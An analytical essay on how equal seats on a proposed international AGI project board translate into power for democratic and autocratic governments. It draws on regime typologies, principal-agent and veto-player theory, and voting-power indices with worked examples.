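# Who holds a country's vote on a shared AGI board: democratic and autocratic members compared

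## The question: a vote belongs to a state, but people decide how it is cast

Under proposals for a joint AGI project, several governments would together fund and oversee the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. A board would make the project's main decisions, and each member state would have a seat, which gives it the right to send a representative and to vote. The possible members have very different systems of government. A German delegate would answer to a government that depends on a parliament and is subject to the courts, while a Saudi delegate would answer to a royal house. If both have the same vote, whose power does that vote increase in each country? And does it give the Saudi king a personal power to block what every other member wants?

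### What the board would decide

Most international boards deal with fairly modest matters. Under the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), UNESCO's Executive Board prepares the agenda for the conference of all members, examines the draft budget and sees that the secretariat carries out the agreed programme. The Council of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approves research programmes, adopts budgets and reviews spending, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. A bad vote in either body may waste money or delay an experiment, but a later vote can usually repair much of the damage.

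One detailed design for an AGI board is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The board's "major decisions" include constraints on the model spec, the document that sets out how the AI should behave and whose instructions it should follow. For example, a constraint could prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. A vote on the model spec is therefore partly a vote on whom the AI obeys. The board would also decide when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

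MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, consider what would follow if developers could reliably make an AI follow a given set of rules. Somebody would have to choose the rules, fill their gaps and amend them, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. If AGI also sped up AI research enough, the project would soon have systems far more capable than any person or rival. It could then automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. At that point, they argue, the project would be a de facto world government, and it would decide whether to hand any power back.

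They describe this work as unfinished and hold its implications weakly. The outcome depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long the acceleration lasts and how far it stays inside one project, and they say nobody yet knows any of these. But the board would matter even if rivals kept pace, because it would decide whom a system able to do most human work is loyal to, a kind of authority UNESCO's board has never had.

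The power to block matters as well as the power to approve. If correcting a known fault in the model spec requires the board's consent, a member that can block the amendment can keep the fault in place. A member that can block deployment can withhold the technology from all the others.

### How a seat works

The phrase "Japan voted against" leaves out the people who decided and cast the vote. The state holds the seat, and normally keeps it when its government falls or its diplomats move on. A delegate casts the vote and answers to a principal, political scientists' term for whoever can instruct, reward and replace an agent. The principal may be a single person, such as a king or a president, or a collective principal, such as a coalition cabinet or a party's politburo, whose members must agree before any instruction goes out. Some decisions also need the consent of a domestic ratifier, usually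 a parliament.

Existing organisations distinguish the state that holds a vote from the delegate who casts it. CERN's *Council rules of procedure* require each member state to appoint one or two delegates, and allow someone else to stand in for a delegate who cannot attend. A state with two delegates still has one vote, although one delegate represents the government's administration and the other the country's scientific interests. The 58 members of UNESCO's Executive Board are states, and each appoints one representative. A state should choose someone qualified in the organisation's fields and keep that person in place for the whole term, unless exceptional circumstances warrant a replacement. This gives the representative some security, but the state still decides whom to appoint.

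Board members can also serve in a personal capacity, using their own judgement and taking no instructions from their home governments. UNESCO began close to this model. Under its original constitution, board members exercised their powers on behalf of the conference as a whole and not as representatives of their governments. In the later version printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1973), East Germany's law gazette, each of the forty members represented the government of the state of which he was a national. Today the members of the board are the states themselves.

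The United Nations' international scientific panel on AI follows the personal model. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) provide for 40 experts serving "in their personal capacity". Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel writes assessments and has no power to direct anyone.

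Even so, states chose the panel's members. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), a report from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, records a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Ukraine abstained and objected to Russia's nominee, saying he had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine's complaint was about dependence, since a government may be able to end an expert's career even if the expert is formally free of its instructions.

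Forethought's board would consist of representatives of countries, so its members would be delegates who vote as instructed. Each country's vote would therefore depend on who instructs its delegate.

### Democracies, autocracies and the likely members

The standard yearly classification of governments comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, sort countries into four classes:

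- In a **closed autocracy** there are no multiparty elections for the executive.
- An **electoral autocracy** holds such elections, but freedom of expression, freedom of association or the fairness of the vote falls too far short.
- An **electoral democracy** has free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory levels of those freedoms and of the right to vote.
- A **liberal democracy** has all this and, in addition, courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, protection of civil liberties and equality before the law.

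At the end of 2025 they counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies. Measurement error could have put 13 of the democracies and 8 of the autocracies on the wrong side of the line, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Autocracies are home to 74 percent of the world's people, who would have no seat in a project that admitted only democracies.

The table shows where Nord and colleagues place Forethought's nine proposed founding members, along with France and the autocracies most relevant to the question. Forethought would encourage China to join, though not as a founder.

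| Class at the end of 2025 | Countries in the class | Possible members of a joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 31 | Australia, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea; France (possibly electoral) |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | United States, United Kingdom, Canada (all three possibly liberal) |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | India, Russia |
| Closed autocracy | 35 | China, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman |

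The entry for the United States is new because the country lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, after more than 50 years. Nord and colleagues found that its elections had held steady, but its score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third within the year, to the lowest level in over a century. Legislative constraints are the more relevant measure for a board seat. After an election decides who the principal is, they determine whether anyone else at home can hold that person back before the next one.

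Some of the placements are open to dispute. Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*, an article based on interviews with the Oslo political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen, describes the elections won by India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as fairly democratic and does not count him as a dictator, but V-Dem's experts put India in the same class as Russia.

### Four kinds of autocracy

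V-Dem classifies countries by their elections, freedoms and constraints. Its classes do not show how many people inside an autocracy share in a decision, which is what matters for who holds the country's vote. Political scientists have a separate typology for this. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz examined 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 and asked who controlled policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus.

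In a party regime, a ruling party holds that control. Most party members have no influence over policy or the choice of leader, so the group that decides is small, but it can sometimes constrain the leader. Knutsen regards Vietnam and Cuba as the closest present-day examples. In a military regime, such as Myanmar, the armed forces rule as an institution, and the officer in charge has to take other officers into account. In a monarchy, such as Saudi Arabia, Qatar or the United Arab Emirates, a royal family has control.

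In a personalist regime, one man, whether soldier or civilian, has discretion over policy and appointments. Knutsen's examples include Russia, Belarus and North Korea. A regime led by a general also counts as personalist if his fellow officers can no longer control him. To tell the cases apart, Geddes and colleagues checked, for example, who commands the security services and whether the leader has had other officers jailed or killed. They could not rely on constitutions, because many autocracies hide their actual rules behind a façade of democratic institutions.

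The two classifications can rank the same countries in opposite orders. V-Dem places Russia a class above Vietnam because Russia holds multiparty elections and Vietnam does not. But according to Knutsen, several members of Vietnam's party elite take part in governing, while power in Russia has become concentrated around Vladimir Putin. If the concern is that one person might control a seat, Vietnam's delegate is less worrying than Russia's.

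China is the hardest case and probably the most important. It is formally a party regime, but Knutsen now counts it as personalist because Xi Jinping heads the state, the military and the party and has gained power at the expense of the party leadership. The large dataset ends in 2010, too early to settle the question. By then, 40 percent of dictatorships were personalist, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, which saw every sign that the trend toward personalist rule had continued. Monarchies are also uncertain, because a royal family may or may not share decisions among its senior members. Geddes and colleagues describe the last shah of Iran as making the basic decisions himself, in consultation with a few advisers he chose.

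### The worry as an argument

It is now possible to state the fear about dictators and equal seats exactly. It has three premises.

1. Delegates vote as their principals instruct them.
2. In an autocracy the principal is one person.
3. The board's voting rule lets a single seat stop a decision.

An autocrat whose country has a seat therefore holds a personal veto, meaning one that a single person can use without anyone else's consent.

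Imagine a board of ten members that can change the model spec only by unanimous vote. Nine members want to correct a fault in the spec, but the tenth is a personalist regime whose ruler likes it as it is. He tells his delegate to vote no, without needing the agreement of any colleague, court or parliament in his country, and the correction fails.

The argument depends on all three premises. If the delegate ignores the ruler's instruction and follows his own judgement, the veto exists but the ruler does not control it. If a politburo has to approve the instruction, the veto belongs to the politburo, and a member who disagrees with the leader has a chance to prevent its use. If the board decides by simple majority, the ruler can dictate his country's vote and still lose nine to one, because formal equality, the rule that every member has the same vote, does not by itself give anyone a veto.

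The label "autocracy" matters to the argument only insofar as it is a good guide to whether one person gives the instruction. Under unanimity, an elected president who can instruct a delegate without asking anybody would also hold a personal veto, as an autocrat would, until he left office.

The instruction on how to vote may change when the person who gives it loses power. Voters can replace a government, and a party can replace its leader. Autocrats also fall. In the data that Geddes and colleagues used, they lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, roughly half as long as their regimes. The successor takes over the seat and may reverse the vote. This limits a veto over next year's budget, but it is a much weaker limit when the blocked decision was urgent, such as an order to halt a dangerous deployment.

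Each premise needs its own test. Finding out whether delegates obey, and whether one person really instructs them, requires theories of delegation and evidence from actual governments. What a single seat can block depends on the voting rule and can largely be calculated from it.

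## Theories of who instructs the delegate

Two of the three premises are that delegates obey and that in an autocracy one person gives the orders. Political scientists have several theories that bear on these premises, though they developed them for other purposes, such as explaining how leaders stay in office or why treaties fail. The theories conflict on how much elected governments differ from autocratic ones.

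### From the citizens to the vote

Principal-agent theory came to political science from economics, and Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006) apply it to international organisations in *Delegation under anarchy*. They define delegation as a conditional grant of authority, which the principal must be able to take back. An actor who can only dismiss someone is not that person's principal. The US Congress can remove a president by impeachment, but it did not give him his office, so it is not his principal in general. If Congress authorises him to design environmental rules on its behalf and can later withdraw that authority, it is his principal for those rules. Donors, lobbies, newspapers and courts can influence an agent without being principals. The same would be true of a parliament that may question its country's delegate to an AGI board but cannot appoint, instruct or recall him.

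In a democracy, authority passes along a chain. Citizens elect a parliament, the parliament supports a government, and a minister appoints the delegate. The delegates together direct the head of the organisation, who directs the staff. In *Executive Boards in International Organizations*, Martinez-Diaz compares the International Monetary Fund's board with those of eleven other organisations and points out that agents at each link have reason to follow the principal immediately above them, and less reason to follow anyone further up. A delegate therefore attends to the minister more than to the voters. The longer the chain, the more likely the result is to differ from what the voters wanted.

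An autocrat who picks the delegate himself delegates only once, so in this respect he controls his country's vote more securely than voters in a democracy control theirs.

According to Hawkins and colleagues, agents can fail their principals in two ways. The first is shirking, or making too little effort, as when a delegate never reads the technical annexes to a model spec. The second is slippage, or shifting policy toward their own preferences, as when a delegate spends two years among the project's engineers and then votes for a faster deployment than their government wants.

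Principals have four main tools against this:

- **Appointment.** A minister who chooses a delegate with the right views has less need to supervise him.
- **Instruction.** The minister can order a particular vote, or can set a goal and leave the means to the delegate.
- **Monitoring.** The minister can read the minutes, ask other delegations what happened or send a second official to watch.
- **Recall.** The minister can replace a delegate who disobeys.

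The tools can substitute for one another, so a loosely worded instruction does not prove that a delegate is free. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could decide which sites to visit and how to collect evidence, but had little real independence because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for specific results. States use similar tools on the organisations themselves. Nielson and Tierney (2003), in *Delegation to International Organizations*, list staff selection, monitoring, procedural checks and contracts, and examine them in the World Bank's reforms and lending between 1980 and 2000.

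The premise that delegates obey is plausible for the vote itself, because an open vote is easy to observe, an instruction to vote no is hard to misread, and recall can be quick. A delegate has more freedom in the bargaining beforehand, since his government cannot easily tell whether the compromise he reports was the best available.

Tight control, however, makes it harder for a board to think strategically. Martinez-Diaz observes that short terms and frequent turnover keep board members loyal to their capitals and prevent them from identifying with the organisation. Strategic work requires long terms, experienced members and some who are independent. An AGI board would take technical decisions that few diplomats understand, so governments would have to choose between delegates they can easily control and delegates with the knowledge to judge those decisions.

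### One principal or several

A coalition cabinet whose parties disagree can still send a single clear instruction. In their study of agents with several principals, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) note that principals who act collectively can be analysed as a single principal. A company's shareholders may disagree about its aims, but its procedures guarantee a collective decision on what to pay the managers. A cabinet that settles its disputes by a vote is in the same position, and the delegate does not need to know how close the vote was.

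In other cases, several bodies instruct the same agent separately. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) gives the example of a police department whose mayor wants less crime, while others press it to avoid racial profiling. Similarly, if the foreign ministry tells a delegate to support an ally and the science ministry tells him the ally's proposal is unsafe, he can choose which ministry to please.

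Even a true collective principal has a weaker hold on its delegate than a single ruler does. Suppose three coalition parties must all agree before they can recall the delegate. If he casts a vote that only one party likes, the other two cannot remove him without its consent. He is safe from recall as long as each of his votes pleases at least one party. A single ruler who disliked a vote could replace him immediately. So when a government is divided, whether it is a coalition or a politburo, some control over the vote may pass to the unelected delegate.

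### What a ruler does with a valuable vote

Principal-agent theory describes how principals get their way, but not what they want. Selectorate theory, set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow, 2003), assumes that leaders of every kind want to stay in office. The "selectorate" is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The "winning coalition" is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy the coalition is roughly the number of voters needed to win an election, while in an autocracy it may be a few hundred officers, officials and relatives.

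A leader can reward his coalition with private goods, such as money, licences and posts, which only supporters receive, or with public goods, such as clean water or national defence, which benefit everybody. The choice depends largely on which gives each supporter more. If a leader has a budget *C* and divides it equally among *W* supporters, each gets *C/W*. If he spends it on a public good worth *v* to each person, each gets *v*. His supporters prefer the public good when *v* is greater than *C/W*, or equivalently when *W* is greater than *C/v*.

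A leader with $1 billion can either divide it among supporters or spend it on a public good worth $500 to each person. Dividing the money gives each supporter more only if there are fewer than two million of them. A dictator with 1,000 supporters can give each of them $1 million, but a president who needs ten million voters could give each of them only $100. The public good is therefore the better way for the president to keep supporters, even if the president is no more public-spirited than the dictator.

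The theory also explains why supporters stay loyal. A supporter who defects to a challenger cannot be sure of a place in the next coalition. If the challenger can pick a coalition of size *W* from anyone in a selectorate of size *S*, the chance of a place is about *W/S*. A state with rigged mass elections might have 1,000 places and ten million eligible people, which makes the chance one in 10,000. Defection is then very risky, so the leader can pay his supporters less and keep more for himself. In a royal house or a junta, the selectorate is small as well as the coalition. With 1,000 places and 5,000 eligible people, the chance is one in five, so the ruler has to share more.

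A seat on an AGI board would yield both public and private goods. A safe model spec is a public good, while contracts for a ruler's companies, early access to the system or payment from another member for his vote are private goods. The theory predicts that a leader with a small coalition will readily give up public goods for private ones, and that his vote will be cheap to buy because the payment is split among fewer supporters. A payment of $50 million comes to $50,000 each for 1,000 supporters, but $5 each for ten million.

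A ruler with a veto would therefore often want to be paid for not using it, and the other members could usually buy him off, except on proposals that threatened his hold on power. For example, if the model spec forbade the AI from helping to suppress dissent, no ordinary payment would compensate a ruling coalition that depends on suppression.

The evidence for the theory is contested, partly because researchers cannot observe the size of a winning coalition directly. They infer it from features such as competitive elections, so its effects are hard to separate from those of democracy as a whole. Clarke and Stone (2008) argued that many of the book's results came from a flaw in how it controlled for democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors replied with new tests and reported that most of the results survived.

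### Ratifiers and veto players

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a leader who needs consent at home as negotiating at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at one, and the parties, ministries and interest groups that must accept any agreement sit at the other. All the agreements these domestic groups would accept make up the leader's "win-set". Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

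Two governments might be deciding what share of a project's computing power outside inspectors should monitor. If the first government's parliament will accept no less than 30 percent and the second's no more than 70, they can agree on any figure in between. If the second country then requires a two-thirds majority for ratification, its limit might fall to 45 percent. The possible range would narrow to between 30 and 45, which suits the second country. But if its limit fell to 20 percent, no agreement would be possible. Tighter domestic constraints therefore improve a country's terms until they prevent a deal.

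This logic puts dictators at a disadvantage. Putnam notes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less able to claim credibly that domestic pressure rules out a bad bargain. Other negotiators can therefore push them further. On this view, the autocrat's delegate should be the most flexible person on the board, which is the opposite of what people usually fear. But the theory shows only that the delegate could concede, not that he would want to.

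Domestic constraints also make a country less reliable. A delegate may sincerely promise money that his parliament then refuses to provide. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from cheating. Countries that aren't democracies can also have ratifiers. In 1930 Japan's constitution, as then interpreted, gave the military a special role in ratifying a naval treaty.

Division at home can sometimes make agreement easier. In one of Putnam's examples, 45 percent of a country's constituents prefer deal A to no deal, and no deal to deal B. Another 45 percent have the reverse preferences, and the last 10 percent prefer either deal to none. Each deal therefore has 55 percent support over no deal, so the negotiator can accept whichever one the other side prefers. If 90 percent had been in the first group, only deal A could have passed.

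Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) extends the point to all political change. A veto player is any person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, such as a second chamber, a president with a veto or a party in a coalition. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and when their views are further apart. An additional player makes no difference if its views fall between those of the existing ones.

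A delegate's instructions can be placed on a scale from 0 (oppose every release of model weights) to 10 (support every release). If the current instruction is 5, a ruler who decides alone and whose ideal is 8 changes it to 8. If a coalition partner with an ideal of 7 must also consent, the partner will accept anything from 5 to 9, because no point in that range is further from 7 than the current instruction is. Adding a second partner with an ideal of 6 narrows the range to between 5 and 7. If the second partner's ideal is 3 instead, the instruction stays at 5, because that partner would reject any increase and the other two would reject any decrease.

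When a delegate's instruction depends on many people at home, the nine other members may persuade him and still be unable to change his vote, because they would have to persuade those people too. A democracy's refusal may therefore last longer than a dictatorship's, since only the dictator has to change his mind.

Both theories are mainly about consent to something new, which matters a great deal for personal vetoes. A parliament that must approve an agreement can block its leader's consent but usually cannot force him to give it. Putnam recognises that the chief negotiator also holds a veto, and his main example is an elected president, Woodrow Wilson. In 1919 perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate favoured the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have accepted. Wilson refused the reservations, and the treaty failed.

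On a board that decides unanimously, domestic ratifiers would add to the number of people who can block a decision, but the leader could still block it himself. He loses his personal veto only if somebody at home can order a yes vote or replace him in time. The prospect of an election can also make it harder for him to reject a popular agreement, since he might lose office by doing so.

Attempts to test these ideas across many cases have had mixed results. *The domestic politics of international negotiations* (2001) combined completed case studies with independent measures of each state's institutions. The institutions affected the bargaining, but only some of the effects matched conventional expectations.

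### The autocrat's problem with able subordinates

A dictator may need nobody's consent, but he cannot attend every meeting himself, and the people he sends may be dangerous to him. In Egorov and Sonin's model of this problem, *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), a dictator appoints a chief minister, the vizier, whom an enemy may then invite to join a plot. A more competent vizier can better judge whether the plot will succeed.

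In a hypothetical example, half of all plotters would succeed 70 percent of the time with the vizier's help, and the other half 10 percent. The vizier gains as much from a successful plot as he loses from a failed one, so he should join only if the odds are better than even. An incompetent vizier cannot tell strong plotters from weak ones, so he gives every plot a 40 percent chance and stays loyal. A competent vizier who is no more ambitious joins the strong plotters because he can recognise them.

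Incentives do not reliably keep a dictator's subordinates loyal. The dictator can promise rewards for loyalty, but nobody can make him keep his promise, and he can punish a traitor only if he survives the plot. He also cannot credibly promise to be lenient with plotters who fail. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak ones, deliberately choose mediocre subordinates.

In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach previews a newer model in which a deputy may seize power himself and the ruler may appoint no one. Incompetent rulers often do best without a deputy. Idi Amin of Uganda, for example, served as his own defence minister. Most other rulers choose someone of middling ability, and only very able rulers can safely appoint an able deputy. Rulers are also more likely to go without a deputy when power is very lucrative. If control of an AGI seat made power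 at home much more valuable, more rulers would presumably want to keep the seat themselves or give it to a close relative.

The trade-off strengthens the premise that delegates obey, because a ruler who selects for loyalty will get it. But it also suggests that his instructions will be poorly informed. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, observe that dictators tend to end up in an informational vacuum, surrounded by loyal and incompetent people. A ruler might then block the correction of a fault in the model spec because nobody near him could explain the fault or dared to. His objection would rest on a mistake, so offers of money from the other members would not help much.

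These models leave out most of a government. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists behind the vizier paper called it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is of little use for precise forecasts. Egorov and Sonin likewise warn against mistaking a game between a dictator and one subordinate for a description of a dictatorship. They also argue that the loyalty problem is less acute where an established ruling party makes the decisions and rotates its leaders. A party regime should therefore be able to send abler delegates than a personalist one.

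### Autocrats who must consult and elected leaders who need not

Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, shows that autocrats often don't act alone, although this section has mostly assumed so far that they do. She studied which governments start military conflicts and divided autocracies by whether regime insiders can hold the leader to account and whether he and those around him are civilians or soldiers. *Jessica Weeks*, a short University of Wisconsin–Madison profile of her, names the four resulting types, which roughly match the familiar ones. "Machines" are close to party regimes, "juntas" to military regimes, and "bosses" and "strongmen" to personalist ones.

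Her explanation depends on who can remove the leader. In a machine, senior party figures can, and they are wary of war. In a junta, officers can, but they view force more favourably. No one can reliably restrain or remove a belligerent boss or strongman, and such regimes also tend to select leaders who like to use force. Consistent with this explanation, she found that civilian regimes with powerful elites were no more belligerent overall than democracies, and that conflict behaviour varied substantially among autocracies. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *ISSF Roundtable 8 7* (2016) inferred that Russia's elite could restrain its president without making the country a democracy.

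The result is strong evidence against treating all autocratic seats as controlled by one person, but it applies only partly to a board. A party's leaders can lose everything in a war, so they pay attention to it, but they may leave a technical vote in a foreign city to the top leader and his staff. The restraint Weeks describes also works largely through fear of later punishment. A leader whose politburo could depose him next year over a bad veto will be more careful, but he can still cast the veto today without asking.

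The contrast is also too simple on the democratic side. Moravcsik, in *Why the European Community Strengthens the State* (1994), argues that international cooperation gives national executives more power over everyone else at home. He names four sources of this power:

- **Initiative.** Ministers decide what to propose abroad and when, so they control much of the agenda at home.
- **Institutions.** Parliaments usually receive a finished agreement that they can accept or reject but not amend.
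- **Information.** Only those who were in the room know what the other governments would have accepted.
- **Ideas.** Ministers can present a policy as the price of cooperation, or as something that partners demanded.

The economic summit at Bonn in 1978 illustrates the argument. West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to extra government stimulus worth 1 percent of national output. He appeared reluctant in public. According to Putnam, he privately favoured the policy but could hardly have got it past his finance ministry, coalition partner and central bank without the summit's package deal. American officials also occasionally invited foreign governments to press the United States harder on oil imports. But the executives still needed domestic support, and Putnam found that the deal was possible only because a strong minority inside each government already wanted what the foreigners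 were asking for.

An AGI board would probably favour executives even more than an economic summit does. Much of its business would be secret, which would increase executives' information advantage, and many votes would need no ratification because the founding treaty would already have authorised them. An elected leader could then instruct the delegate alone, as a dictator could, unless national law gave someone else a say. Some parliaments have responded to such executive advantages by claiming the right to instruct their ministers before a vote. This right bears directly on Moravcsik's argument because it applies before the executive has committed the country.

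### Predictions that records could test

Each theory has consequences that researchers could look for in voting records, aid figures or the careers of diplomats.

| Theory | What it predicts | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Principal-agent theory | Delegates stray from instructions more often in secret ballots, in long terms and under divided governments | Open and secret ballots on the same question; recalls of delegates |
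| Selectorate theory | Governments with small winning coalitions sell votes for less, and few people share the proceeds | Aid and loans around important votes, and who benefits |
| Two-level games | Governments with strong ratifiers conclude fewer agreements, on better terms, and break more promises against their will | Ratification delays and unpaid pledges |
| Veto players | Positions change less when more parties or chambers must consent | Votes on recurring resolutions before and after elections |
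| Loyalty-competence trade-off | Insecure personalist rulers send loyal but less qualified delegates | Ambassadors' training, careers and family ties |
| Elite constraint | Party regimes behave more steadily than personalist ones | Votes before and after a change of leader |
| Executive dominance | Elected leaders' votes can depart from the wishes of their parliaments | Parliamentary resolutions set against votes cast |

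Observers cannot tell from an ordinary vote who instructed the delegate. If a ruler and his politburo agree, the delegate votes the same way whichever of them is in charge. Likewise, an elected president who has parliament's support may cast the same vote as one who ignored parliament. The theories predict different votes only when these actors disagree or when the people in power change. A country's votes should shift abruptly when a personalist ruler falls and his successor relies on different supporters. The votes should hardly change when a party regime or coalition government replaces its leader but still needs the consent of the same people.

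## What one seat can do under different voting rules

The third premise in the argument about dictators and equal seats is that a single seat can stop a decision. Anyone who knows the voting rule can test this by listing every way the members could vote and counting how often one member's vote changes the result. The test requires little knowledge of the member governments.

### Decisive votes on a board of five

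A board of three democracies and two autocracies, with one vote each, is voting on a correction to the model spec. For any one delegate, the other four can divide between yes and no in 16 ways (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). If the correction needs three votes, that delegate decides the result whenever exactly two of the others vote yes, which happens in 6 of the 16 cases. Voting theorists call each of these cases a "swing".

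The Banzhaf measure of voting power is the proportion of cases that are swings, here 6/16. It treats all 16 cases as equally likely, as if every delegate voted by tossing a coin. Lionel Penrose proposed the measure in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 (Napel 2017, *Voting Power*).

In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed separate measures of a member's power to block proposals and its power to get them passed, which Leech (2002) sets out in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*. Both measures count the member's swings, which are the sets of yes votes that pass a proposal but would fail without that member. The "power to prevent action" divides the swings by the number of winning combinations, meaning all the sets of yes votes that pass a proposal. This gives the chance that the member could have stopped a proposal that passed, and a member with a value of 1 has a veto. The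 "power to initiate action" divides the same swings by the number of losing combinations, which gives the chance that the member could have rescued a proposal that failed.

| Votes needed | Swings for each seat | Winning combinations | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Chance that a proposal passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 6 of 16 | 16 | 6/16 | 6/16 | 16/32 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 of 16 | 6 | 4/6 | 4/26 | 6/32 |
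| 5 of 5 | 1 of 16 | 1 | 1 | 1/31 | 1/32 |

The votes are equal in every row, but only unanimity gives a single member a veto. If four votes are enough, an autocrat who objects alone loses four to one, though any two members, including the two autocracies, could block a proposal together. If three votes are enough, the autocracies cannot block anything without a democracy's help, and the three democracies can pass whatever they agree on.

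The Banzhaf measure of a seat's power falls from 6/16 under majority rule to 1/16 under unanimity, even though unanimity gives the seat a veto. Under unanimity, a member's vote changes the outcome only if the other four all vote yes. In the other 15 cases, the proposal fails anyway. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) treats this as a defect. Five members with vetoes can act together as a dictator, so each should count as at least one-fifth as powerful as a dictator, and 1/16 is well below that.

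*A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) proposes a measure that also gives credit for partial influence. For example, if two members vote no under unanimity, neither could have changed the result alone, but together they caused it. On the five-seat board, this measure gives each member 0.225 under unanimity and 0.6 under simple majority. So even by a measure designed to treat vetoes properly, a seat has less power overall under unanimity, because the member can block any proposal but loses most of its power to get one passed.

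When Britain and the United States were designing the International Monetary Fund, the Americans, who then had 33 percent of the votes, wanted major decisions to require four-fifths of the total so that they could block any they disliked. John Maynard Keynes objected that the rule would limit their power to make changes as much as it increased their power to stop them. Leech later calculated that, at the fund's 85 percent threshold, the powers of its five largest members were all close to zero except the American power to prevent decisions, which was total. A dictator with a veto on an AGI board could similarly keep an existing model spec in place, but he could not write a new one without the other members.

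With weighted voting, a seat has a veto if the rest of the board doesn't have enough votes to pass a decision. A seat with 20 percent of the votes can block a decision that needs 85 percent on its own, but not one that needs 60 percent. A seat's share of the votes can be a misleading measure of its power. In an example from Napel, three members have 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal, so all three have the same voting power.

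It is uncertain which rule a real AGI board would adopt, but past practice makes unanimity quite likely for the most important decisions. *Lit review of some international organisations* (Hadshar, 2026), an informal survey, describes a study of about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. In that study, smaller organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity, and how democratic the founders were made no significant difference. Hadshar also finds that the strictest rules usually apply to money, security and amendments. A small board would therefore probably require unanimity to amend a model spec, even if all its founders were democracies.

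### A board of two

If only two governments run the project and have equal votes, a majority requires both of them, so majority rule and unanimity are the same. Each seat is decisive in one of two cases, when the other votes yes. Each has a power to prevent of 1, because no proposal can pass without it. A joint project between one democracy and one personalist regime would therefore give the ruler a personal veto under either rule, provided he alone instructs his delegate.

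The two governments could avoid deadlock by giving one of them a casting vote, but then their votes would no longer be equal. They could also let either member act alone. Coleman's example is a fire alarm, which any one person may raise and nobody else can prevent. This rule might suit an emergency halt to a dangerous deployment, but it would be disastrous for the release of model weights. Coleman's other example is a group of farmers beside a stream, any one of whom can pollute it for all the rest. Any government with a copy of the weights could likewise release them alone, whatever the board had voted.

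A third equal member removes the automatic vetoes, because two of the three can then outvote the other.

### From the seat to the people behind it

So far this section has treated the seat as a single voter, but the people who decide how it votes may have very different shares of its power. In Coleman's method, as Leech describes it, a person's power through an institution is their power inside it multiplied by the institution's power outside. A ruler who alone instructs the delegate has a power of 1 at home, so he keeps his seat's full 6/16 under simple majority and its full veto under unanimity.

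The comparison most generous to a democracy assumes a referendum before each board vote. Suppose 100 million citizens vote, each choosing yes or no independently with equal probability. A citizen decides the country's vote only if all the others split evenly. Napel gives the approximate chance of this among *n* voters as the square root of 2/(π*n*). For 100 million voters, it is about 0.00008, or 1 in 12,500.

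That chance is surprisingly high for such a large electorate because independent coin flips rarely stray far from an even split. The typical deviation among 100 million is only about 5,000 votes. Under simple majority, the seat has a 6/16 chance of deciding the board's vote, so the citizen has about a 0.00003 chance of deciding it. Under unanimity, the ruler could have stopped any proposal that passed, while a citizen would have had a 0.00008 chance of stopping it. Under either rule, the ruler has about 12,500 times the citizen's power.

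Real elections are much less close than the coin-flip model predicts. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the model on American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. The model predicts that the percentage margin between the parties in a state is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of voters (an exponent of −0.5). The best-fitting exponent was −0.16. They found similarly weak relationships in elections to American state legislatures, the US House and Senate, and European national parliaments and offices.

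The coin-flip model fails because voters influence each other and react to the same events, such as a recession or a scandal that moves millions of votes in the same direction. Gelman and colleagues checked this explanation by removing national swings from the data and then randomly reassigning congressional districts to states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what the model predicts.

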